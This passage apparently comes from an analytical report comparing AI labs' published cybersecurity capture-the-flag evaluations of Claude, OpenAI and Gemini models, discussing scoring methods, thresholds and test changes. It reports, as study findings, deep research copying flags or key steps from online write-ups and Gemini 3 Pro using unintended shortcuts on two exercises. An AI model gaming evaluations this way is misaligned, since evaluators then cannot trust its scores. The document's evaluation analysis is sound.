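Anthropic ran 34 of the 40 tasks in Cybench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of them at least once (44%) and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 (41%). Anthropic did not report how it chose the 34 tasks or how many attempts the models had. On all 40 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored between 38%, if it had failed the six missing tasks, and 53%, if it had solved them all. Anthropic did not consider Cybench important to its assessment of risk and included it mainly so that people could compare Claude with other companies' models.

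The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41%, and Zhang and colleagues had measured 17.5% for the June version, but the test conditions differed. The October version had several attempts at each task instead of one, and it was tested with a different harness on six fewer tasks. The upgrade may have helped, but we can't tell by how much from these two scores.

### How much changed between 3.5 and 3.7

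Anthropic reported scores for the older and newer models on the same exercises, both in its own suite and in Cybench. This is the soundest comparison in its documents from this period. In a chart of results by category, Anthropic scored both models over 30 attempts, or five on the ranges. It did not confirm that the older model had the new terminal tool or that the version tested was helpful-only. If the older scores came from an earlier run with weaker tools, part of the gain came from the harness.

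The gain is small in any case, from 13 to 17 of the 36 exercises. The evidence for improvement is strongest if Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything the older model had solved plus four more exercises. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight. One extra Cybench task is weaker evidence still.

However, a count of exercises solved at least once can hide an improvement in reliability. Anthropic noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved some pwn exercises more consistently than before, but a model that goes from one success in 30 attempts to 20 scores the same under pass@30. This may be why Anthropic's March post describes a "clear improvement" on Cybench while the card shows a difference of one task. In the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts each.

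The same post says that Anthropic's best model a year earlier, which would have been Claude 3 Opus, solved about 5% of Cybench. In less than a year, Claude also went from solving under a quarter of the InterCode exercises, the high school set on which Turtayev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, to solving nearly all of them. These changes are too large to be explained by luck, and Anthropic was confident that contamination did not explain them either, because it had written additional exercises of its own to check.

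Better elicitation may explain part of the rise. A better harness alone had nearly doubled GPT-4o's InterCode score, and Anthropic was improving its elicitation throughout 2024. Contamination is possible on Cybench too, because the training data for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran to April 2024 and could have included some solutions. Claude almost certainly became much better at these exercises over the year, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

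The scores may also understate the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main new feature was extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but Anthropic switched that mode off for the capture-the-flag and Cybench tests in its March post.

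## OpenAI from o3-mini to o3, January to April 2025

Between 31 January and 16 April 2025, OpenAI published capture-the-flag results for five more models in four system cards. On the professional tier, o3-mini scored 21% and o3 scored 59%, but scores did not rise steadily from one to the other. Deep research reached 70% in one configuration, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored 2%.

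| Card | Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| 25 February | Deep research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| 25 February | Deep research, browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
| 16 April | o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |
| 16 April | o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |

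All of these are pass@12 scores. o3-mini and o4-mini are smaller reasoning models. Deep research is an agent that searches the web over many steps and reports what it finds. It runs on an early version of o3 optimized for browsing. GPT-4.5 is a very large model that, unlike the other four, was not trained to reason at length.

### What changed in the test

OpenAI (2025) tested o3-mini under the same conditions as o1, with 12 attempts per exercise and up to 60 rounds of tool use. By then it had repaired the broken exercises, less than 10% of the collection, but it did not rerun the older models on the repaired versions. The o1 and GPT-4o scores it printed for comparison came from its earlier cards, and it offered them "for reference only". OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) added that they might be too low.

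This matters most for the comparison between o1 and o3-mini. The two cards don't establish that o3-mini was better than o1 at professional exercises. The score on that tier rose from 13% to 21%, a difference of about six exercises if the tier had 80, and OpenAI might have repaired that many. The eight-point gap is also within the margin of error. Comparisons among the 2025 models are safer, because OpenAI used the repaired exercises for all of them.

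Starting with deep research, OpenAI used the same ambiguous 16-rollout method as for o3. If the later scores are pass@16, they have an advantage over o3-mini's of at most about 11 points. It would be that large only if the model had roughly a 7% chance of solving each exercise in a single attempt. Deep research without browsing scored 26 points above o3-mini on the professional tier, so most of that rise must come from something else.

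OpenAI also stopped stating a limit on rounds of tool use after the o3-mini card. Between the January and February cards, it extended its rule against one-step exercises to most of the high school tier. If it did this by replacing easy exercises, the later high school test was slightly harder than the one on which o3-mini scored 61%.

For the pre-mitigation version of deep research, OpenAI adjusted the run-time settings and available tools by hand to get better results without browsing. It did not do this for the browsing configuration or for any other model. The deep research scores in the table are for the post-mitigation version, so the adjustment should not have raised them. But in a comparison based on the pre-mitigation version, gains from the extra elicitation would look like gains from the model itself.

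### Solutions on the web

OpenAI has not published its list of exercises, but the exercises are publicly available, and players often post write-ups of their solutions. Deep research could look up a write-up during the test, while a model without internet access could benefit from one only if it was in its training data.

OpenAI found many rollouts in which the model had taken a crucial step, or the flag itself, from a write-up of the same exercise. Other cases were harder to classify. Sometimes the model came across part of a write-up, or an exercise's source code, without looking for the solution. In other cases it looked for the solution but found a write-up of a different exercise, which OpenAI does not count as contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) similarly divides contamination in web-searching agents into three levels, from search results that reveal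 only a benchmark's name to pages that contain both the question and its answer.

OpenAI then removed the rollouts in which the model had found hints or flags and recalculated the average success rate of a single attempt.

| Tier | Pass@1 with browsing | After removing contaminated rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

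These drops imply that many rollouts were contaminated. If all the attempts in a tier are pooled and every removed rollout had captured the flag, OpenAI would have removed about one in seven professional rollouts and three in ten collegiate ones. The shares were higher if some of the removed rollouts failed despite the hints.

After the filtering, the success rates with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing had probably not made the model meaningfully better at hacking and that most of the apparent gain came from contamination.

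Filtering out attempts can bias the success rate in ways that hiding the solutions would not. If deep research tended to search for a write-up when it was stuck, the filter mostly removed attempts that would otherwise have failed, and the remaining success rate is too high. An exercise that lost all of its attempts would also drop out of the average. The runs without browsing don't have these problems, and their similar success rates are the best reason to trust the filtered figures. Legitimate searching could still have helped by an amount smaller than the margin of error.

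### What the 70% means

OpenAI used pass@1 for this analysis because it no longer had enough rollouts for pass@12, the chance of success in 12 attempts. It had started with 16 rollouts per exercise, so an exercise that lost five or more had fewer than the 12 needed. Pass@1 can be calculated from however many remain.

As a result, there is no corrected version of the 70%, which counts an exercise as solved whether deep research broke into the system or read the answer on a web page. Subtracting the 12 points that the professional tier lost at pass@1 would not correct it, because repeated attempts magnify contamination. If the model cannot solve an exercise itself but finds the solution online in one attempt out of ten, that exercise adds 0.1 of a solve to pass@1 and 0.72 to pass@12.

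Deep research scored 47% without browsing, which is the best available estimate of what it could solve on its own in 12 attempts. Its success rate per attempt without browsing was probably near the filtered figure of 17.7%, which suggests that much of the 47% depends on having many tries.

Real attackers can use search engines too, and *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) treats searching for relevant techniques as a normal part of solving an exercise. It counts searching as cheating only when the solver relies on an existing write-up of that exercise. OpenAI made roughly the same distinction, which seems right because a write-up exists only when other people have already broken into that exact system, and an attacker with a new target will not find one.

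Lee and colleagues saw the same effect in a different agent, which solved 12.6% of the exercises in a public benchmark without web search and 24.1% with it. They found 71 cases of cheating in the logs, and in 63 the agent had copied the flag directly.

Contamination from online solutions has been much rarer in other tests. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported from a search of the center's old test transcripts that at least 0.3% of its Cybench attempts had succeeded because the model found a solution online. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The models CAISI checked had to reach the web through general coding tools, whereas OpenAI had trained deep research specifically to browse. The amount of contamination evidently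 depends on the model and the harness, so readers can't apply deep research's discount to other browsing scores.

OpenAI planned to block sites that carry solutions and to build new exercises that had never been online. According to NIST, scores fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked one site that hosted many of the benchmarks it was using.

Turning off browsing does not remove solutions that a model memorized in training. Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization. The agents they tested solved 14.4% of the old benchmark exercises but only 6.3% of those in five live competitions, where no write-ups existed yet, though the live exercises may have been harder. In a second experiment, they told one agent not to use prior knowledge of the exercise, and it solved 35 of 360 instead of 49. That difference could be chance, and the instruction may also have discouraged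 the agent from using legitimate knowledge. The evidence for memorization is suggestive at most. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much memorized solutions contributed to its CTF scores, including o3's 59% and deep research's 47%.

### Why OpenAI rated deep research Medium

Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. It passed the company's Medium threshold for CTF scores both with and without browsing. It did not reach the High threshold even with the contaminated attempts included. Including them was sensible for that check, since the model would also have fallen short without the unfair help.

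OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for Medium and High. If it used a single professional-tier cutoff for each, its ratings imply that Medium began above o3-mini's 21% and no higher than 47%, and that High began above 70%. It may instead have combined scores from the professional and collegiate tiers.

It is less clear how a CTF score bears on the definition of Medium risk, which concerned how much a model speeds up human attackers. OpenAI inferred from the scores that deep research advanced real-world exploitation enough to indicate Medium risk. It stressed that the model scored "nearly 3x higher than o1" on the collegiate tier without browsing, but the published scores were 55% for deep research and 13% for o1, a ratio of more than four. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

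After raising the rating, OpenAI argued that CTFs do not represent real operations. A player gets one well-defined task, clear guidance that includes a hint about the approach, and a linear path to the flag. An attacker has to link several weaknesses over a long period while avoiding defenses, and work out which of a network's many flaws are worth pursuing. OpenAI thought most exercises covered only a small part of one of these difficulties. It concluded that releasing deep research did not pose a significant risk to the general public.

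These are good reasons to doubt that deep research could run an attack alone, but they cast less doubt on its ability to help a skilled attacker, who could plan the operation and give it the individual problems. The Medium risk level was mainly about that kind of help, so OpenAI's argument supports ruling out High more than it eases concern about Medium.

OpenAI said it would add more CTFs to its tests, build a cyber range, and write small exercises that imitate specific behaviors from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

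### GPT-4.5 and the value of reasoning training

OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 by scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It did not add the reasoning training used for o1 and o3-mini. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model but not a frontier model.

More pre-training seems to have helped with easy exercises. GPT-4o had scored 20% on the high school tier with 12 attempts, and GPT-4.5 scored 53%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although the exercises had changed somewhat. Scores on the professional tier did not clearly improve. GPT-4o had scored 1%, and GPT-4.5 scored 2%, which would be one or two exercises out of 80.

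o3-mini makes a useful comparison because it had nearly the same scores as GPT-4.5 on the lower tiers. It was 8 points ahead on the high school tier and 5 points ahead on the collegiate tier, and either gap could easily be luck. On the professional tier it was 19 points ahead, which is well outside the margin of error. o1's results show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 scored slightly above o1's published figures on the two lower tiers and 11 points below on the professional tier.

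The likely explanation is that reasoning training matters most for exercises that require many dependent steps, but the comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4.5 is not controlled. The two models also differ in size, training data and probably much else. A proper test would compare versions of one pre-trained model with and without reasoning training, and OpenAI did not publish CTF scores for such a pair.

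The scores also don't show which skill GPT-4.5 lacked. It may not have understood the harder exercises, or it may have understood them but failed to keep working productively through dozens of commands. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 on general autonomy and AI research tasks and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1. The weakness therefore extended beyond hacking, which makes a failure to keep working productively a little more likely.

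### o3 and o4-mini

In April, OpenAI charted only scores without browsing for o3 and o4-mini, because models with browsing could look up the answers. The highest score on professional challenges was 59%, up 12 points from the 47% that deep research scored without browsing seven weeks earlier. Deep research's 70% isn't comparable because it was achieved with browsing.

This also compares deep research, which used an early version of o3 tuned for browsing, with the finished o3. O3 did better on all three tiers. With 80 professional exercises, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, or about 11 if the two models' results on the same exercises had a correlation of 0.5. So o3 was probably better than deep research at professional exercises.

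The 38-point gap between o3-mini and o3 is much more reliable, because it stays well outside the margin of error even after subtracting the 11 points that the change in rollouts could have added. The 20-point gap between o3-mini and o4-mini is less reliable, since the same subtraction would leave only 9 points. These scores are all from the original set of exercises. OpenAI re-ran o3 on a harder set that July.

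OpenAI attributed the improvement over earlier reasoning models to better tool use and the ability to use long rollouts. This is plausible, but the harness may also have contributed. In January, a model had to stop after 60 rounds of tool use. If OpenAI relaxed that limit for o3, a model able to work productively for longer would have scored higher partly because of the extra rounds. Rerunning o3-mini under the April conditions would have separated the two effects, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

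Irregular also tested both models on its own exercises, which covered evading detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Difficulty | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of 36 exercises, so this test does not support the 18-point lead that o3 had over o4-mini on OpenAI's professional tier. o3 improved on o3-mini here too, solving several exercises the older model had failed.

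These results are hard to compare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4 of 13 medium exercises, even though the same company helped design that test and supplied the difficulty labels. Anthropic's suite had different categories, with no separate one for evasion, and OpenAI did not state how many attempts its models had.

Irregular reported that o3 and o4-mini showed some strategic planning but sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. According to OpenAI's summary, they also tended to mistake small setbacks for serious failures and change their whole strategy. Irregular concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

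### The first cyber range

The o3 card also contained the first results from the cyber range that OpenAI had promised in February. In one of the range's two scenarios, the model had to reach and extract sensitive data from a realistic imitation of a small online retailer's network. In the other, a deliberately simple exercise on two machines, it had to gain higher privileges and read protected information.

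OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help. At the first level, the model got only the objective and a login key. At the second, it also got a rough plan. At the third, it got part of the code needed to solve the scenario. At each level, OpenAI ran 30 trials of the retailer scenario and 16 of the simple one. It reported pass@12 for the first two levels and pass@1 for the third.

No model solved either scenario when given only the objective or when given the plan. When given the solver code, o3 and o4-mini completed both scenarios in a large share of trials, and o1 and o3-mini completed the simple one. The 16 failures on the simple scenario are weaker evidence of inability than the 30 on the retailer scenario, because a model with up to about a 17% chance of success per attempt could plausibly fail all 16.

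OpenAI also tracked how far the models got, but warned that this measure was rough because it left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically. In the retailer scenario, o3 and o4-mini made little progress when given only the objective and much more when given the plan, which listed the relevant parts of the network and the order in which to approach them. Much of their difficulty was therefore in working out where to go. In the simple scenario, o4-mini reached the last step without help.

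These results support OpenAI's view that CTF scores don't carry over to longer operations, but two scenarios are a very small sample. o3 failed one scenario that OpenAI described as closer to a CTF than to a network, which is not surprising, because it also failed about 40% of the professional exercises even with 12 attempts. The retailer scenario is better evidence because it was built to require exploration and planning.

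The runs with solver code measure tool use more than hacking skill. Older models did poorly in the retailer scenario even with the code, and sometimes misread it. o3 and o4-mini stayed on task and ran complicated commands correctly, which fits OpenAI's explanation for the two models' higher CTF scores.

### Why OpenAI did not rate o3 High

The day before the o3 card, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework that had no Medium level, so it only had to determine whether o3 and o4-mini had reached High. The lack of a level for o3 therefore does not mean that OpenAI thought it less dangerous than deep research, which was rated Medium under the old framework. o3 scored higher than deep research without browsing, and it would presumably have been rated Medium under the old framework too.

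OpenAI had also changed the definition of High. In the 2023 version, a model could qualify by attacking hardened targets using a detailed strategy supplied by a human. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's examples were automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the new threshold "pretty vague".

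OpenAI said it kept o3 and o4-mini below High because the models had not succeeded sufficiently on the professional CTFs and had not solved either range scenario without solver code. The range result is the stronger reason, because the range tests something close to what the definition describes. The CTF result is hard to assess, because OpenAI did not state what professional score would have been sufficient, or whether the cutoff that deep research had missed with a score of 70% still applied under the new definition.

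## Google's Gemini models, from 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI rated o3 below its High level, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cybersecurity. Google's scores need careful reading because it counts how many exercises a model solved at least once in dozens of attempts, its sets have as few as 12 exercises, and it replaced most of them while scores were rising.

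### The three early test sets

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes their hacking ability without giving scores. With access to a command line, the strongest models solved various entry-level exercises, but all of them struggled with exercises that required longer exploration and planning.

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for two early Gemini models as a comparison for Google's smaller open models. Google used three sets of exercises: 76 easy ones from InterCode-CTF, the public high school benchmark; 13 medium ones of its own; and 13 hard ones based on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice breaking into vulnerable machines. Google later described the three levels as suited to a college student, a graduate student and an experienced security professional.

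| Model | InterCode-CTF | In-house | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 of 76 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 of 76 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

The last row comes from Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had between 5 and 30 attempts at each exercise, depending on the exercise's complexity. *Gemma 2* doesn't state how many attempts the two older models had.

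The gains on the first two sets are too large to be luck. 1.5 Pro solved 34 more InterCode exercises than 1.0 Ultra, and 2.5 Pro solved seven more in-house exercises than 1.5 Pro. Better models may not explain all of the gains, since a better harness alone had nearly doubled GPT-4o's InterCode score. The in-house exercises may also have leaked into training data, because *Gemma 2* links to a public code repository for them.

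Google's InterCode scores are not comparable with anyone else's. For security reasons, Google leaves out exercises that require internet access, so its set of 76 differs from the 85 that Turtayev and colleagues used. They had already declared the benchmark saturated in December 2024.

By mid-2025 Google agreed that the InterCode and in-house exercises were too easy, and the Hack The Box challenges too hard, to show much about how 2.5 Pro differed from Gemini 2.0. Scores on the first two sets had barely changed between those generations, so most of the in-house gain since 1.5 Pro had already happened by 2.0.

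A more basic limitation was that Google considered the three sets relevant to only one of the two critical capability levels for cybersecurity then in its framework. A model would reach that level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, if it could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for example by automating them. It would reach the other, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it could help people with high-impact attacks enough to cut the overall cost by a factor of ten or more. A model that does badly on the three sets cannot automate a whole attack, but it might still speed up a human attacker at stages the exercises don't cover.

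### From real attacks to "key skills"

Google's replacement, the key skills benchmark, is based on how attacks happen. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in this area is that it could make slow or expensive parts of an attack faster or cheaper. A defender can't learn which parts those are from a high score on a reverse engineering exercise.

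Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and with Google's data on past incidents. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, based on how often each type occurs, how much damage it does and how likely AI is to help with it. They divided the attacks into seven standard stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise. To find these, they used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others.

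Finally, they picked 50 exercises that test skills needed at the bottlenecks. The exercises came from Irregular's unpublished library, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Experts assigned the difficulty levels by judgment, checking them against public exercises:

| Level | Exercises | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | Following basic instructions |
| Easy | 8 | Exploiting common weaknesses in new contexts, within reach of a practitioner with limited experience |
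| Medium | 28 | Several steps, such as combining exploits |
| Hard | 12 | Combining several insights with difficult implementation, challenging even for experienced practitioners |

The first model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both strawman exercises, four easy, four medium and one hard. It had 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one command. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which means staying hidden and hard to trace, but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the operational security exercises depended less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. On other challenges, the model often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of a failed approach.

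The difference between skills supports the case for a broader benchmark, because ordinary capture-the-flag exercises mostly test exploitation, which was this model's weakest skill. But the benchmark only partly meets the framework's goal. Rodriguez and colleagues want to measure how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, while Google reports how many exercises Gemini solved, so someone still has to judge how much a given score would save an attacker.

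### Scores on the hard level

Google tested Gemini 2.5 on 48 exercises, leaving out the two strawman ones. It grouped them under reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of 8 easy exercises, 14 of 28 medium and 6 of 12 hard. Google called the hard-level result "surprisingly high". In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the same 12 hard exercises, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

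| Published | Model | Hard exercises solved | Attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 1 of 12 | Not stated |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 12 | 30–50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 75 |

The rise from one to six is partly due to differences in testing. In Google's July comparison, the older models had only 10 to 30 attempts per exercise. Google also left out five exercises for Gemini 2.0 Pro and warned that its scores were not directly comparable.

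Extra attempts don't explain the rise from 6 to 11 hard challenges solved, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro. Google's November report lists 100 attempts for 2.5 Pro, so Google must have run the model further since July, but the 2.5 models' score on the hard level was still 6 of 12.

Gemini 3 Pro had other advantages, however. Older models had 40 steps per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro had a higher limit that Google did not specify. It was also the only model with web search, a tool for reading long files and, on Windows machines, Python. Web search is less of a problem here than it was for OpenAI's deep research, because solutions to unpublished exercises should not be online, but the model could still look up techniques. Google did not report running 2.5 Pro with the new tools and step limit, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from the effect of the new setup.

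Google DeepMind acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison. It chose to measure the newest model as accurately as possible rather than keep conditions constant, because it says older models are further from dangerous levels. That is the right priority for a safety test, though it makes progress from one model to the next harder to track.

Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts on two of the eleven exercises it solved. Google's experts examined the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the exercises only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. Without them the score would be 9 of 12. If Gemini 3 Pro solved everything that 2.5 Pro had solved plus five more, there would be a one in sixteen chance of all five differences favoring the same model even if the two were equally good. Gemini 3 Pro was probably better at hard exercises, but 12 exercises are too few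 to tell how much better.

When a Gemini model writes a command in the wrong format, Google's harness returns the error and allows up to five tries before the step fails. Formatting errors, which OpenAI blamed for o1's low results, should therefore affect Gemini's scores less.

### What the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro meant

Google sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels to allow for progress between rounds of testing. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google considers it unlikely that any model will reach the critical level before the next round. If a model crosses the threshold, Google can no longer assume this, so it can't rely on its normal testing schedule.

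Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but not for Cyber Autonomy Level 1. Google thought a revision might reach the critical level for uplift within the next few months, so it planned to test cyber capabilities more often and sped up its work on safeguards. *Gemini 2.5* reports that no model reached the critical level in the additional tests. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card (2025) Google published on 1 August, was the second model to cross the uplift alert threshold.

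Google placed 2.5 Pro below the critical level because it still struggled with many of the hard exercises, the ones most representative of real attacks. This is reasonable but imprecise. The alert followed from a threshold that Google set in advance but did not publish. The finding about the critical level depended on expert judgment, because no number of solved exercises corresponds to a tenfold fall in an attacker's costs. A score of 6 of 12 also doesn't show how often an exercise took dozens of attempts, which matters a great deal to an attacker trying to save time.

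The detailed results also came late for people already using the model. Google had been offering preview versions since the spring, but according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated on 9 May, the full technical report would not come out until after general release.

### A harder test for Gemini 3 Pro

By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost all of the hard exercises, so they could no longer support the argument Google had made in July. Google had expected this and had worked with the same outside company on a second version of the benchmark. Each exercise in the first version tests one bottleneck, while the second version has 13 simulations of complete attacks, in which a model must get through several stages in a row. The simulations cover all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues identified.

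Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulations. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was still below the critical level, although it remained above the alert threshold. If the model had 75 attempts at each simulation, as the report's general description suggests, its chance of success per attempt was very probably below 4% on every one. Google did not report how far the model got before failing, or how older models did.

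Gemini 3 Pro's failure to complete whole attacks is good evidence that it could not carry them out alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, the only cyber level Google listed for this model. Google had argued in July that poor results on its older exercises could not rule out uplift, because a model might still help humans with individual stages. The same reasoning applies to the new simulations, since a model that solves 11 of 12 hard exercises on single bottlenecks might be quite useful to a human who can link the stages.

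Google had evidence beyond the simulations. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than humans at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Google had also studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, asking experts what each stage cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It did not publish the resulting estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, so readers can't check how far the model's help fell short of the critical level. Google deployed safeguards as a precaution anyway.

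In September 2025 Google published the third version of its framework, which changed the definition of the critical level, Cyber Uplift Level 1. The definition no longer included a tenfold reduction in cost. A model now reached the level by providing enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google wanted to assess likely real-world harm rather than capability in isolation. So 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both below the critical level, but under different definitions.

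Google also retired the three older sets, which it said added little to the key skills benchmark. That was true of the two easy sets. But the Hack The Box challenges had been uninformative in July because they were too hard, and Gemini 3 Pro had improved so much that it might have solved several. Running them again would have extended the only hard series of scores that went back to Gemini 1.0.

### Google's hard level and OpenAI's professional tier

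Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6 of 12 on the hard key skills exercises is difficult to compare with o3's 59% on OpenAI's professional tier, because tests described as professional level can differ in difficulty. Google described both the key skills exercises and the Hack The Box challenges as suited to an experienced professional, but 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of 13 Hack The Box challenges. It had fewer attempts at those, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

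The exercises test different things. Google's are private, unlike OpenAI's, and they include reconnaissance and avoiding detection, which are not among OpenAI's categories.

The number of attempts also differs. OpenAI reports pass@12, while 2.5 Pro had at least 30 attempts at each key skills exercise, which favors Google's model. Google did not publish success rates per attempt, so outsiders cannot recalculate its score as pass@12. Even if the exercises and attempts had matched, the margin of error on 6 of 12 is about 28 percentage points either way, a range that includes the scores of o3, o4-mini and deep research without browsing.

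o3's failure on all four of Irregular's hard exercises looks like a better match, because the same company supplied Google's exercises. But the two suites were different, and a model with a 50% chance on each exercise would still fail all four one time in sixteen.

### The 2026 models

Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), again placed the new model above the alert threshold. The model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro at cyber tasks but had not reached the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. Google revised its framework again in April. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google added "tracked" levels, which require assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level.

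In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. This is more serious than the alert for 2.5 Pro, which concerned what a later model might do, but less serious than the designation Google had set out with Gemini 3 Pro for a model that might already be at a critical level. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the passage and complains that the report gave many scores with no way to tell what they meant. thezvi also accuses Google of switching which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

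For the Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind also publishes scores on benchmarks for which it reports competitors' results. The key skills benchmark is not one of them. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell if a vulnerability is exploitable, Argon scored 42.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model built for software engineering and security, scored 54.8%. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google ran Carbon's cyber evaluations without guardrails, so refusals should not have lowered its scores.

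## Anthropic from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, May 2025 onward

Anthropic, like Google, kept changing its exercises while its models improved. Between May and November 2025, it published capture-the-flag results for six Claude models in five system cards, and the number of Cybench tasks changed with each card. The improvement is clear despite these changes. In May, the best Claude models needed up to 30 attempts per task to solve a little over half of Cybench. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about four fifths of it with one attempt per task.

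### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It tested them on a larger suite of exercises than it had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved 17 of 36, and this time it also ran hard exercises. An exercise counted as solved if the model found the flag at least once in 30 attempts.

| Category | Exercises run | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
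|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Pwn (binary exploitation) | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **58** | **31** | **25** |

Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy exercises, 5 of the 15 medium ones and 3 of the 14 hard ones. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard exercises. Opus 4 solved the only hard reverse engineering exercise but neither of the two medium ones, so failing medium exercises was a poor reason to skip the hard ones, as Anthropic had done when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

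The network category is the smallest, with four exercises worth 25 percentage points each, so Opus 4's 50% and Sonnet 4's 25% differ by one exercise. In cryptography, one exercise is worth less than 5 points.

Across the whole suite, Opus 4 solved six more exercises than Sonnet 4 and did at least as well in every category. If the models differed on only those six exercises, two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided only one time in 32. The category scores include Cybench tasks, on which the two models tied, so most of Opus 4's lead probably came from the exercises that Anthropic and its partners wrote.

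Irregular, which again helped run the tests, published its own account, *From Scripts to Strategy*. It gives the same numbers of solved exercises but a total of 48 instead of 58, which makes Opus 4's overall score 65% rather than 53% and Sonnet 4's 52% rather than 43%. It isn't clear which total is right. Irregular's 80% for Opus 4 on web exercises matches Anthropic's 12 of 15. But Anthropic's charts for Opus 4.5 that November had totals of 13 for web, 18 for cryptography, 7 for pwn and 6 for reverse engineering, which add up to 48 with May's four network exercises. The counts of solved exercises are safer to quote than either percentage.

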